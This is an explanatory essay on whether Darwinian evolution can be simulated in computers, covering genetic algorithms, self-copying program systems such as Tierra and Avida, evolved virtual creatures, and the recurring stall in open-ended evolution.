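# Can Darwinian evolution be simulated in computers, and what do its failures imply for AI?

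## What counts as Darwinian evolution in a computer?

Digital evolution is evolution among computer programs or pieces of data instead of animals and plants. Researchers have run it since 1953. Some wanted to study how evolution works under controlled conditions, others wanted designs that no engineer had thought of, and a few hoped that a computer left running long enough would develop something like an ecosystem. The programs adapt, often in ways that surprise the people who wrote them, but nearly all stop producing anything new after a while. Why they stop is primarily a question for biology, but it also bears on artificial intelligence, because natural evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, and because developers now copy, modify and discard AI models on such a scale that some researchers ask whether selection acts on the models themselves.

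To decide whether any of this is evolution in Darwin's sense, we need a test that does not mention animals. The usual one comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin wrote that a population will change while these principles hold.

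The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later pointed out a flaw in the last principle. If tall individuals have more offspring this year and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage by then. So the trait itself has to be heritable, and in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) prefers Lewontin's 1980 wording, in which the conditions are variation, heredity and differential reproduction.

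Lewontin stressed how much his principles leave out. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so a population evolves whether offspring resemble their parents because of chromosomes or because of upbringing. They do not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, natural selection is at work. The individuals do not have to be alive. Lewontin's example was test-tube experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that replicates it, occasionally making errors. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, one mutant molecule doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The tube contained no cells, only molecules that differed from one another and multiplied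 at different rates, which strings of ones and zeros in a computer's memory can also do.

Godfrey-Smith adds a case that matters for self-copying programs, which often outcompete each other by copying faster. Suppose every individual of types A and B splits into exactly two, but A takes one day and B takes two. Each individual has the same number of offspring, but after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. Differential reproduction therefore has to cover the rate of copying as well as the number of copies. He also does not require variation to be random, although many people assume it must be. Selection can act on directed variation too, meaning changes proposed by a system that aims at improvement, but selection then explains less of the result.

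### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The best-known way to meet the three conditions in software is the genetic algorithm, which the computer scientist John Holland first described in the 1960s. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes a loop that starts with a population of random bit strings. The program scores each string with a fitness function, a formula the programmer writes to measure how well the string solves some problem. It then picks pairs of parents at random, favouring those with high scores. To produce offspring, it usually swaps the parents' bits after a random point (crossover) and occasionally flips a bit (mutation). The offspring replace the old population, and the program scores them in turn.

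TJHSST's classroom exercise *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand* is small enough to follow on paper. The task is to find the whole number x between 0 and 31 for which x² is largest. The answer is 31, so it is easy to see how the algorithm is doing. Each candidate is a string of five bits, read as a binary number, and coin tosses determine the first four candidates.

| String | x | Score (x²) | Share of total score | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
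|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 0.49 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 1 |

The scores add up to 1,170, and a string's expected number of copies is four times its share of that total. The actual number is set by spinning a roulette wheel four times, with each string given a slot proportional to its share. Goldberg recommends this as an easy method in *A Simple Genetic Algorithm*. In this example, the actual numbers of copies were close to the expected ones.

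The program then pairs the parents and swaps the tails of their strings. If 01101 is paired with 11000 and the cut falls after the fourth bit, the offspring are 01100 and 11001, or 12 and 25. If 11000 is paired with 10011 and the cut falls after the second bit, the offspring are 11011 and 10000, or 27 and 16. Without anyone specifying which bits to change, the average score has risen from 292.5 to 438.5 and the best from 576 to 729.

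Mutation has played no part so far. At the rate Mitchell gives as typical, one flip per thousand bits, it would change one of this population's twenty bits about once in fifty generations. The algorithm still depends on it. Only one of the four new strings, 01100, has a 1 in the third position, and it has the lowest score. There is a 71 per cent chance that none of the next four spins will select it. Crossover can only reshuffle bits that the population still has, so after that loss nothing above 27 could appear until a mutation restored the missing 1. Given enough mutations, the population will eventually produce 11111, and improvement will stop because no string scores higher under the formula.

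Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, its hereditary material, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that result. Here, the genotype is the string 11000 and the phenotype is the number 24. The two differ more in another of Mitchell's examples, where a string of 200 bits encodes 100 moves for a robot (forward, backward, left or right) and the score depends on how near the exit the robot ends up. Mutation and crossover alter the string, but selection depends only on the route it produces.

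### Taking the score away

The strings in a genetic algorithm are passive data. A separate program reads and scores them, copies some and deletes the rest. A researcher can instead run the strings as programs and remove the external copying step, so that only those that happen to copy themselves multiply.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, built such a system at Google. It holds 524,288 programs, each 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, an old microprocessor. In every round, each program has a one-in-64 chance of having one byte changed to a random value. The system then selects programs, pairs each with a partner, usually a neighbour on a grid, and joins the two end to end into a 64-byte block. It runs the block as code from the first byte for a fixed number of instructions, then cuts it in half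 and puts the halves back in the two grid cells.

The system itself never copies a program, and random code rarely does either. But if the first program happens to contain instructions that copy its own bytes into the second half of the block, it overwrites its partner. Two copies of the first program then remain, each able to do the same to its next partner. Researchers use the term "digital organism" for a program like this, which copies itself with errors and competes for memory or processor time.

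Cicala and colleagues included a test in which each program, before the pairing, is given some numbers and has to compute a particular polynomial of them. Passing raises the program's chance of being selected for an interaction from 0.3 to 1 (less a penalty for slow solutions in some runs). This resembles a fitness function, except that passing only makes an interaction more likely, and a program that computes the polynomial perfectly but cannot copy itself leaves no descendants.

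Early in the runs, the first self-copiers to spread needed all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic. As they took over, they overwrote the programs that could solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell. A genetic algorithm that scored the same polynomials would have favoured the solvers throughout. Later, a shorter self-copier displaced the first ones, using a Z80 instruction that moves a whole block of memory at once. It took up only a few bytes, and task-solving code accumulated in the rest. The shorter copier also took over, more slowly, when the researchers switched off the test's influence on pairing. Their explanation is that it was more likely to still work after mutations, although no score rewarded this robustness.

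In an earlier experiment with no task, reported in *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that self-copiers tend to arise from random programs in several simple languages without an explicit measure of fitness. This can happen even without background mutation, because the programs modify themselves and one another. In another minimal language they describe, self-copiers are possible but have not so far appeared. Removing the fitness measure is not enough to produce digital organisms, and much depends on the experimenter's choice of language.

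### Explicit and emergent fitness

The formula x² is an explicit fitness function, a score written by the programmer that determines which candidates the algorithm copies. For the self-copying programs, fitness is emergent. It is their success in surviving and copying themselves, which results from events inside the simulated world. This fitness is not written in the code, but a researcher can measure it afterwards by counting descendants.

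Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare explicit selection to horse breeding in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. A breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses, and an engineer who wants a walking robot keeps the controllers that move the robot furthest before it falls. Both are artificial selection, in which people decide which members of the population reproduce, even if the engineer delegates each choice to a formula. Natural selection is the same process without anyone choosing. Score-based copying is therefore closer to breeding than to natural selection, although Goldberg calls it "an artificial version of natural selection".

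Lewontin's conditions hold either way, and Godfrey-Smith thinks biology has no theoretical need for the distinction. In software, the distinction is useful because it shows where a limit comes from. The search for the largest x² ends once it finds 11111. Emergent fitness has no such built-in endpoint, because what helps a program multiply depends on the other programs around it, which are also changing.

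The ecologist Thomas Ray made this the main argument for Tierra, his own system of self-copying programs. "Such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection," he wrote in 1991, because organisms judged by a score the programmer wrote are not free to find their own ways to succeed. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, quotes the passage but accepts only part of it. Ray expected creatures to find new ways of exploiting each other, but they can do so only if the simulated world permits new kinds of interaction, which self-copying alone does not guarantee. Taylor also reports the objection that the programmer always designs some part of the reproductive process in advance. In the Google experiment, for instance, the researchers decided that programs would meet in pairs and that one could overwrite the other.

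### Open-ended evolution

Researchers have wanted to create evolution with no fixed endpoint since the field began. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a machine that could build a copy of itself and pass on mutations. The machine would use one description twice, first following it as instructions to build the new machine and then copying it into that machine. Von Neumann died in 1957, before anyone had run the design on a computer.

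By then Nils Aall Barricelli, who worked in von Neumann's group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had carried out the first substantial experiments. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, have repeated some of them. Barricelli's world was a row of 512 cells, either empty or holding a number. A number copied itself to a cell as many places away as its own value, collisions caused mutations, and a number that landed where another had just been could make a further copy. Groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, and parasites appeared among them. (Barricelli, in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, took care to say that they were not living in the usual sense.)

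Barricelli wanted these groups to undergo "unlimited evolution", the older name for what researchers now call open-ended evolution (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015, *Digital Genesis*). A working definition is evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms without limit. A stream of variants that make no difference to survival would not qualify.

*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists several definitions, some of which differ greatly. The philosopher Mark Bedau requires an indefinite supply of new kinds of adaptive response to new kinds of challenge. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues require the possibility of an indefinite increase in complexity. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry require only that the possible types far outnumber the individuals in any realistic population. This last condition is very easy to satisfy in a computer, since there are 2^256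 possible programs of 32 bytes and the Google experiment had 2^19 programs. But a system can meet it and still settle into a small part of the space of possible programs. Bedau's definition is closer to what people find remarkable about life, but it is much harder to measure, and the field has no agreed way to do so.

### Two senses of an effective simulation

Whether computers can simulate evolution effectively depends on what one wants from the simulation.

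Computers can reproduce evolutionary dynamics that biologists already know. Adaptation and parasitism both appeared in the systems described above, parasitism within a few years of the first electronic computers. Lehman and colleagues suggest that such systems are real instances of evolution, not imitations of it. This seems right on Lewontin's conditions, because the copying, the errors and the unequal numbers of descendants all actually occur in the machine's memory. Their paper presents 32 anecdotes selected from 90 submissions, including cases where digital evolution arrived at the same solutions as nature. Because Lehman and colleagues were collecting surprises, the anecdotes are good evidence that such things happen but poor evidence of how often.

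No computer simulation of evolution has yet matched life's continuing inventiveness. Taylor reviewed the field in 2014 and found no system with a lasting internal drive towards greater diversity and complexity. A year later, he and his co-authors described the typical run as an initial burst of interesting activity followed by a nearly stable state with no further qualitative change. In this state, called the stall here, the simulation keeps running but produces no more adaptive novelty. In 2024, Soros and colleagues still considered re-creating open-ended evolution an unsolved challenge.

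A population can satisfy Lewontin's conditions and still not evolve, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses. If each of two types does better when it is the rarer one, for example, selection can hold the population at an even mixture. Barricelli concluded from his first runs that at least one further principle was necessary to explain how a process like biological evolution begins, and he proposed symbiosis (*Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, 1954, English translation 2026). Yet according to Ashford and colleagues, his worlds with a single set of rules throughout produced symbiotic organisms but no open-ended evolution. Michael Conrad and Howard Pattee, who built an artificial ecosystem, wrote in 1970 that even within an ecosystem, variation and natural selection were "not necessarily sufficient to produce an evolution process".

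## What have self-copying programs evolved?

Two decades after Conrad and Pattee wrote this, Thomas Ray put a single self-copying program into a simulated computer called Tierra. As Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, he deliberately skipped the origin of life by writing the first organism by hand, and he hoped for a digital parallel to the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animal life more than 500 million years ago. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions.

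### How Tierra works

Ordinary machine code is poorly suited to evolution because almost any random change to a working program breaks it. Ray therefore designed a simulated computer with a machine language meant to let programs survive mutation. Simulating the computer was also a safety measure, since the evolved programs are only data outside the simulation and cannot spread like computer viruses.

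Tierra's language has 32 instructions, each written in five bits, so flipping a bit always turns one valid instruction into another. Other machine languages can look just as small, but their instructions include numbers, such as memory addresses, and each combination of instruction and number is effectively a separate instruction. Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, has about ten instructions, but Ray estimated the total at about 10^11 when the numbers are counted. Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program has to build any number it needs by flipping the lowest bit of a register (a storage slot in the processor) and shifting the bits to the left.

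Jumps from one part of a program to another also work without numbers. Ray took the idea from proteins, which find each other by complementary shapes rather than coordinates. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing and serve only as markers, written here as 0 and 1. If the pattern 0001 follows a jump instruction, the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues from there. The search can extend beyond the program's own code.

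All the programs share one block of memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. Only the program that owns a part of the soup can write to it, but any program can read or execute another's code. The operating system gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. Once the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program that makes errors moves up, so the reaper mostly removes old and faulty programs. Mutations come from random bit flips in the soup, from copying errors (about one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 copied instructions), and from instructions that occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

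Ray's ancestor has 80 instructions, 48 of them markers. He wrote it for debugging the simulator and gave it no abilities beyond copying itself. It searches for the markers at its two ends, subtracts one address from the other to find its length, and requests a free block of memory of that size. It then calls its copy procedure, which copies the instructions into the block one at a time, and a divide instruction sets the copy running as a separate program. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy. One ancestor and its descendants fill the soup after executing about 400,000 instructions in total.

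### Parasites and their enemies

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor's copy procedure begins with the marker 1100. If a mutation changes this to 1110, which marks the end of the program, the mutant calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions to its offspring. The offspring lack the copy procedure and cannot reproduce alone. But when one of them calls the procedure, the search continues into neighbouring programs, and the parasite executes a copy procedure there if one is within range (usually 200 to 400 instructions).

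Parasites do not harm the host directly, but they compete with it for space and copy themselves faster because they are shorter. When hosts become rare, most parasites cannot find a copy procedure, so their calls fail. These errors move the parasites up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. With mutation switched off, the two populations rise and fall in the cycles of ecologists' predator-prey models. Parasites can also keep a community diverse. Ray started one soup with self-copiers of 20 different lengths, and only the eight shortest were left after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite and ran the soup for a similar time, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite.

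Some hosts with 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. A parasite placed between two of them reproduced for a while and then disappeared, although it could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. A page on Tierra from the art festival Ars Electronica attributes such immunity to host code that no longer preserves the record of where a program starts and how long it is. A parasite that runs this code loses the record of its own start and length. The host must therefore measure itself again before every copy, and parasites can get round the defence by doing the same. In Ray's tests, one parasite with 51 instructions survived among the resistant hosts, while fourteen others of the same length failed. The successful one descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one.

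Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray describes an 80-instruction "hyper-parasite". When a parasite calls its copy procedure, control never returns to the parasite. Execution continues into the hyper-parasite's own code, which writes the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's registers. From then on, the parasite's processor time is spent copying the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left communities of close relatives, in which 61-instruction "social" programs evolved. These can reproduce only beside a similar program, because one of their jumps lands at the end of the neighbour's code, and execution then continues into their own. Cheaters with 27 instructions then invaded by sitting between two social programs and capturing control as it passed from one to the other.

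Tierra can also be set to favour short programs by giving every program the same slice of time. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest self-copier had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. In another run, programs lost the marker at their end and calculated their length by doubling the distance from their start to a marker in the middle.

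Ray's longest runs gave each program time slices proportional to its length, so size in itself was neither an advantage nor a penalty. The runs lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions. At first, programs about 80 instructions long dominated, for 178 million executed instructions in one run and 1.44 billion in another. Then, within one or two million more, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. After that, the communities alternated between long periods when one or two lengths dominated and chaotic periods when many lengths coexisted. Two communities died out soon after the dominant length shifted to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray had not changed the mutation rate as the programs grew, and he suspected that programs of that length could no longer copy themselves accurately. He did not see any other community settle at substantially larger sizes, although programs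 grew to more than 23,000 instructions in one run that rewarded size.

Ray called this open-ended evolution. His evidence was mainly the variety of programs, such as the 1,180 different lengths that appeared in one run, but a program can have a new length without having a new ability. Researchers later measured the complexity of Tierra's programs and found no growth.

### Avida and the evolution of EQU

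Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began Avida at Caltech in 1993. It keeps Tierra's self-copying programs and addressing by template but changes two rules. By default, a program cannot read or run another program's code, which rules out parasites like Tierra's. Programs can also get extra processor time by performing logic functions that the researcher has chosen to reward. As in the Google experiment, a rewarded program still has to copy itself, and whether a mutation helps depends on everything else the program does.

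*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known Avida experiment, which addressed an old objection to Darwin, that a complex organ is useless until all its parts are in place. A logic function called EQU ("equals") stood in for the complex organ. It compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's language has 26 instructions, and only one, nand, performs logic. It outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. EQU requires at least five nand operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs. The shortest EQU program that the researchers could write had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

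They rewarded nine functions. Performing a function that needs one nand operation doubled a program's processor time, and the reward doubled again for each additional nand the function needs, up to a factor of 32 for EQU. Rewards for different functions multiplied, but a program could earn each only once in its lifetime. Every population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that had 50 instructions and could perform none of the functions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program and the rest were filler. Each offspring went into its parent's grid cell or a neighbouring one, replacing whatever was there. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's copying speed.

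| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tested more genotypes on average than the populations with all nine rewards (21.5 million against 12.2 million), because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. They failed because they lacked selection for simpler functions from which EQU could be built. No particular simpler function had to be rewarded, however. The 360 populations were divided among 36 reward schemes, which covered every way of removing the rewards for one or two simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once under each scheme.

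Because the software records every birth, Lenski and colleagues could follow a lineage from the ancestor to the first program with EQU. In the population they studied most closely, this took 111 steps, counting only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The last step changed a single instruction, but EQU depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and disabling any one of them destroyed it. The simpler functions the program still performed used 22 of those 35. The record shows that the program evolved gradually, which someone who saw only the finished version might think impossible.

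One of the harmful mutations came immediately before EQU appeared. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genotype. To test whether EQU depended on the mutation or had appeared despite it, the researchers reversed it in the first program that could perform EQU. The program lost that ability, which shows that a harmful mutation can be a step toward a new function. The mutation just before EQU was harmful in only five of the 23 populations, and EQU depended on it in three of those five.

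Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that the theory requires such rewards, since Darwin explained complex organs as the product of useful intermediate stages. Their reply seems decisive to me if the experiment is judged as a test of Darwin's explanation.

 

The experiment is weaker evidence about where novelty comes from, because the researchers chose which intermediate functions to reward. They also rewarded only nine functions. A program that performs all nine gets 2^25 times (about 33 million times) the processor time of an equally long program that performs none, and after that only more efficient copying can improve it. The lineage in the case study reached all nine at step 306 and underwent 38 more changes before the run ended.

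### Copiers that nobody wrote

Ray and the Avida team both wrote their first organism by hand, but self-copiers can also arise in random code. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits the computer scientist John Koza with noticing that a random search through programs written in Lisp finds some. The Google experiments described earlier also began from random bytes, and their results give some idea of how hard it is to get a self-copier this way.

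The main system in *Computational Life* uses BFF, a variant of a minimal programming language in which only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions. The soup contains 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, which meet in pairs as in the Z80 experiment. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copiers took over within 16,000 rounds. They were rarely present at the start, since they took over within 128 rounds in only three of 1,000 runs. Takeovers did not depend on random mutation either, so the researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs changed themselves and each other.

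Some of the same researchers later qualified this conclusion. The 2024 team had noticed self-copiers only after the copiers had taken over and made the soup easier to compress. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that recognises a single self-copier, and counted how many programs they had to examine before finding the first one.

| Method | Programs examined, on average |
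|---|---|
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Running the BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful number added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup is about six times better than blind sampling at finding self-copiers, but sampling from a better mixture of bytes easily outperforms the soup. The comparison is not entirely fair, because whoever chose that mixture knew which bytes were instructions. Still, it undermines the idea that interaction between programs is an especially powerful way of finding self-copiers. Knierim and colleagues also blocked the step-by-step assembly of longer sequences from shorter copied ones. Self-copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. Interaction is needed for spreading, because programs spread by overwriting other programs they meet.

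The choice of language matters more. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, no self-copier appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest handwritten self-copier in *Computational Life* is 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of SUBLEQ. Handwritten copiers spread quickly in both versions, so the difficulty lies in finding one. There are about 10^60 possible sequences of 25 bytes, so a self-copier will not arise by chance unless a great many of them can copy themselves or smaller steps lead to one.

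### After the first copy

In BFF and Forth, evolution continued after the takeover, but it mostly improved the copying. The one-byte Forth copier evolved into programs that copied all 64 bytes, and several variants were still competing after 20,000 rounds. In a version with one long memory and no separate programs, the copiers acquired a stretch of code at the front that did nothing, probably because execution began at random places and the padding made it less likely to begin in the middle of the working part. On the Z80 processor, several copiers shared the grid, competing with or relying on one another, until block-copying programs took over, as in the later experiment. The researchers describe their evidence of growing complexity as anecdotal.

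Cicala and colleagues went further by giving their programs a task besides copying. They divided the Z80 programs among 32 grids and assigned each grid a different polynomial to compute. In five per cent of pairings, the partner could come from any grid, so code that solved one problem could reach programs working on another. Over a million rounds, the populations evolved programs that both copied themselves and computed quadratic and cubic polynomials, even though the Z80 has no multiplication instruction.

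Without exchange between grids, no grid got beyond linear polynomials. When whole populations worked on a single polynomial each, in separate runs, they solved at most 15 of the simplest ones. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Populations in Avida similarly failed to evolve EQU when it was the only task rewarded. But a good order for the intermediate tasks was not obvious in advance. When the researchers trained whole populations on one polynomial after another, a sequence from easy to hard worked markedly worse on quadratics and cubics than one that followed the ancestry of earlier successful programs.

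When the researchers disabled the Z80's block-copy instructions, the programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time, but this loop reliably took over only in runs with tasks. When slow solutions carried a penalty, a minority of runs produced programs that behaved differently in the test and in the pairing. These programs checked a register that was usually nonzero during the test and always zero during the pairing, and stopped early only if it was nonzero.

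Having to evolve their own copying, however, made programs worse at solving problems. In a control experiment where the system copied programs automatically, as a genetic algorithm does, populations solved more of the harder tasks. Their programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic and never lost a solution to a faulty copy. The self-copying programs reached their solutions by more varied routes, though. Cicala and colleagues write that the 32-byte limit and the lack of any way for programs to solve a task together both restricted what could evolve. With 64 grids and more tasks, some programs computed sixth-degree polynomials.

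### Real evolution within narrow limits

Researchers can study selection, parasitism and arms races in these programs much as a microbiologist would in bacteria. Ray ran his programs alone and in pairs, and found that the parasite could reproduce only with a host. Lenski and colleagues ran the same evolution experiment fifty times and reversed individual mutations to see which mattered. Few biologists can repeat evolution or test mutations as thoroughly in living organisms.

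Self-copying programs have evolved a much narrower range of abilities than living things. In Tierra and in the soups without tasks, nearly every innovation was a way to copy faster or more reliably, or to exploit another program's copying. Logic and arithmetic appeared where researchers rewarded programs for solving problems from a fixed list. Faster computers have not changed this so far. The Forth system with one long memory executed about three billion instructions per second, slightly more than Ray's longest run executed in total, though the two systems' instructions are not equivalent. The Forth system's copiers kept changing but tended to stay broadly similar to the first successful ones.

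## What have simulated creatures and ecosystems evolved?

A Tierra program has no body and nothing to do except copy itself, so most of what evolved in Tierra concerned copying. Other researchers have evolved creatures that swim, see, hunt or hold territory. These behave in more varied ways than self-copying programs, but it is much less clear that a richer world keeps evolution going for longer.

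### Bodies bred for a task

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Karl Sims (1994) evolved bodies and nervous systems together. His creatures consist of blocks linked by flexible joints, with a network of artificial neurons controlling the muscle forces. The program builds both the body and the network from the genotype, which is a directed graph (nodes connected by arrows). As Sims (1994) explains in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, the graph can define a part and its controlling neurons once and then repeat them, so a creature with several similar limbs does not need separate instructions for each.

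Sims wrote different fitness functions for swimming, walking, jumping and following, and tested each creature in simulated water or on simulated land. A genetic algorithm bred each new population from the creatures that did best at the task. The population was several hundred, according to his notes to *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a video of the results.

This is artificial selection, but one task is a less simple case. In it, two creatures competed for possession of a block, according to Thomas Ray's summary, *Karl Sims -- Virtual Creatures*. A programmed score still determines which creatures reproduce, but each creature's score depends on its opponent, so the winning strategy can change as the opponents evolve. Even so, creatures evolving in virtual worlds tend to converge on a single body plan within a run, unlike animals in nature.

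More than thirty years later, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, used a similar method to study the evolution of eyes, but press accounts gave a different impression of the method. Lund University wrote in *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision* that the creatures "weren't given any instructions", although it also mentioned tasks. The news site Infobae reported that no goal had been programmed in advance, and heise online wrote in *AI Simulates Evolution* that the eyes arose "without external specifications".

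The paper defines a fitness function for every task. In the detection task, an agent gains 10 points for reaching a sphere representing food, loses 10 for reaching one representing poison, and loses 2 for touching a wall. The score also depends on how the agent's distance from the food changes. Before scoring each agent, the program trains it from scratch for up to a million steps by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. A search algorithm then uses the scores of 16 agents to choose the designs for the next generation. Each agent trains alone and the algorithm does all the copying, so this is not the ecosystem of reproducing creatures that Infobae describes.

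The press accounts are right that the score rewards only what an agent does, not the eyes it has, so the algorithm had to find which eyes helped. Every population began with variants of an agent that had one eye with a single photoreceptor, so the first agents were not blind, although Lund University and Infobae both suggest they were. Mutations could add or remove eyes and photoreceptors or move the eyes around the body.

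The eyes that evolved depended on the task. Agents that had to get through a maze quickly first evolved many single-receptor eyes, like an insect's compound eye. From about generation 15, many had fewer eyes with more receptors in each, and they ended up with seven eyes of four receptors each, spread around the body. Tiwary and colleagues compare these to the unusual "eyelets" of strepsipteran insects and note that their model leaves out several factors that probably favour true compound eyes. Agents that had to tell food from poison evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. The researchers ran the evolution five times with different random seeds.

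In a second experiment they kept the forward-facing eyes and initially let only the pupil size mutate. The pupils shrank almost to pinholes, which gave a sharper but darker image, and performance levelled off. At generation 30 the researchers also allowed mutations in an optical element that could bend light. Performance dipped at first because the element began with random shapes. By generation 50 the shapes were slightly convex, and they later became focused lenses, which let the pupils widen again without blurring the image.

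This is good evidence that a lens can evolve in small steps when selection acts only on behaviour. It also shows that the earlier improvement stopped because the population had reached the best design its mutations allowed. Improvement resumed only after people added new kinds of mutation.

### Creatures that reproduce inside their world

The creatures in Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld (1993) live on a plane, where they search for food, use up energy and mate with one another, with no breeder choosing which of them reproduce. *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence* (Channon and Damper, 1998) describes their seven built-in behaviours: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, focusing and lighting. Genes determine a creature's size, strength, top speed and lifespan, as well as the general layout of its neural network. The program fills in the detailed wiring at random, and the network then learns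 during the creature's life.

Yaeger reported creatures that fled, fought back, grazed, foraged and followed others. Channon and Damper doubted that genetic evolution had produced much of this. They suggested a test in which newborn creatures would get networks with random settings, and thought it conceivable that the same behaviours would appear through learning alone. They did not run the test, so their objection is unconfirmed. If it is correct, it would also limit novelty, because each creature starts learning afresh and cannot pass on what it has learned. Even where genes do matter, evolution need not keep making creatures more complex. In *How Evolution Guides Complexity*, Yaeger (2009) found his results consistent with the view that evolution does not always push complexity in the same direction.

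Channon and Damper designed their own world, Geb, to avoid the problem, and its organisms do not learn. They also thought machine code was too brittle for long-term evolution, so they chose neural networks, which usually still work after small changes. Geb is a grid of 20 by 20 squares whose opposite edges join. Each square holds at most one organism, so the population cannot exceed 400. An organism can turn left or right, move forward, kill the organism in front of it, or try to reproduce with it. Its genes are rules for growing its network from three starting nodes, and some of the network's inputs come from the outputs of nearby organisms.

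In Geb, simple strategies such as always moving forward and killing dominated for the first ten or twenty thousand time steps. Then, in every run, a species took over whose members turned in circles while trying to kill and reproduce at the same time. Their outputs stimulated each other's networks and kept them all turning quickly, so an attacker needed nearly perfect timing. They also mated with a neighbour just before killing it. Geb normally places a newborn on the far side of the mate, so the offspring landed out of the killer's path.

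The circling species left some squares empty, and "rebels" evolved that could use them. A rebel turned to face a member of the dominant species and held its direction while trying to kill and reproduce. No score rewarded either strategy, and the second evolved in response to the first. Channon and Damper plotted a typical run of about 200,000 time steps, and changes in the rates of killing and reproduction suggested that more species followed. But they could not work out what the later organisms were doing, and wrote that it was hard to tell whether new behaviour was still emerging. They also recognised that a fixed list of actions limits what can evolve.

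Geb later passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution, and Channon responded by looking for weaknesses in the test. *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019) measured the complexity of the most complex organism in much longer runs, some of which lasted years and included billions of reproductions. Enlarging only the world or only the maximum network size eventually stopped increasing this complexity. When Channon enlarged both, it kept increasing as far as he tested, but only logarithmically. Each doubling of the limits added about the same amount of complexity, so ten such gains would require a thousandfold increase in the limits. This is the best evidence among these worlds for continuing growth, but it also suggests that further growth soon requires far more computation.

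### A much larger world

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute built much larger worlds for *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). The largest measured 1,024 by 1,024 cells, about 2,600 times as many as in Geb. The population sometimes exceeded 60,000, and runs lasted two million time steps unless every agent died first. Runs in the largest worlds took about ten hours on one modern graphics processor.

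Each agent has its own neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers and no memory. Agents receive no training data or reward, and they don't learn during their lives. The first agents have random networks, and each child receives its parent's network with small random changes. To reproduce, an agent has to collect enough water, energy and biomass, the material that bodies are made of. The total biomass never changes, and when an agent dies, its biomass stays where it died.

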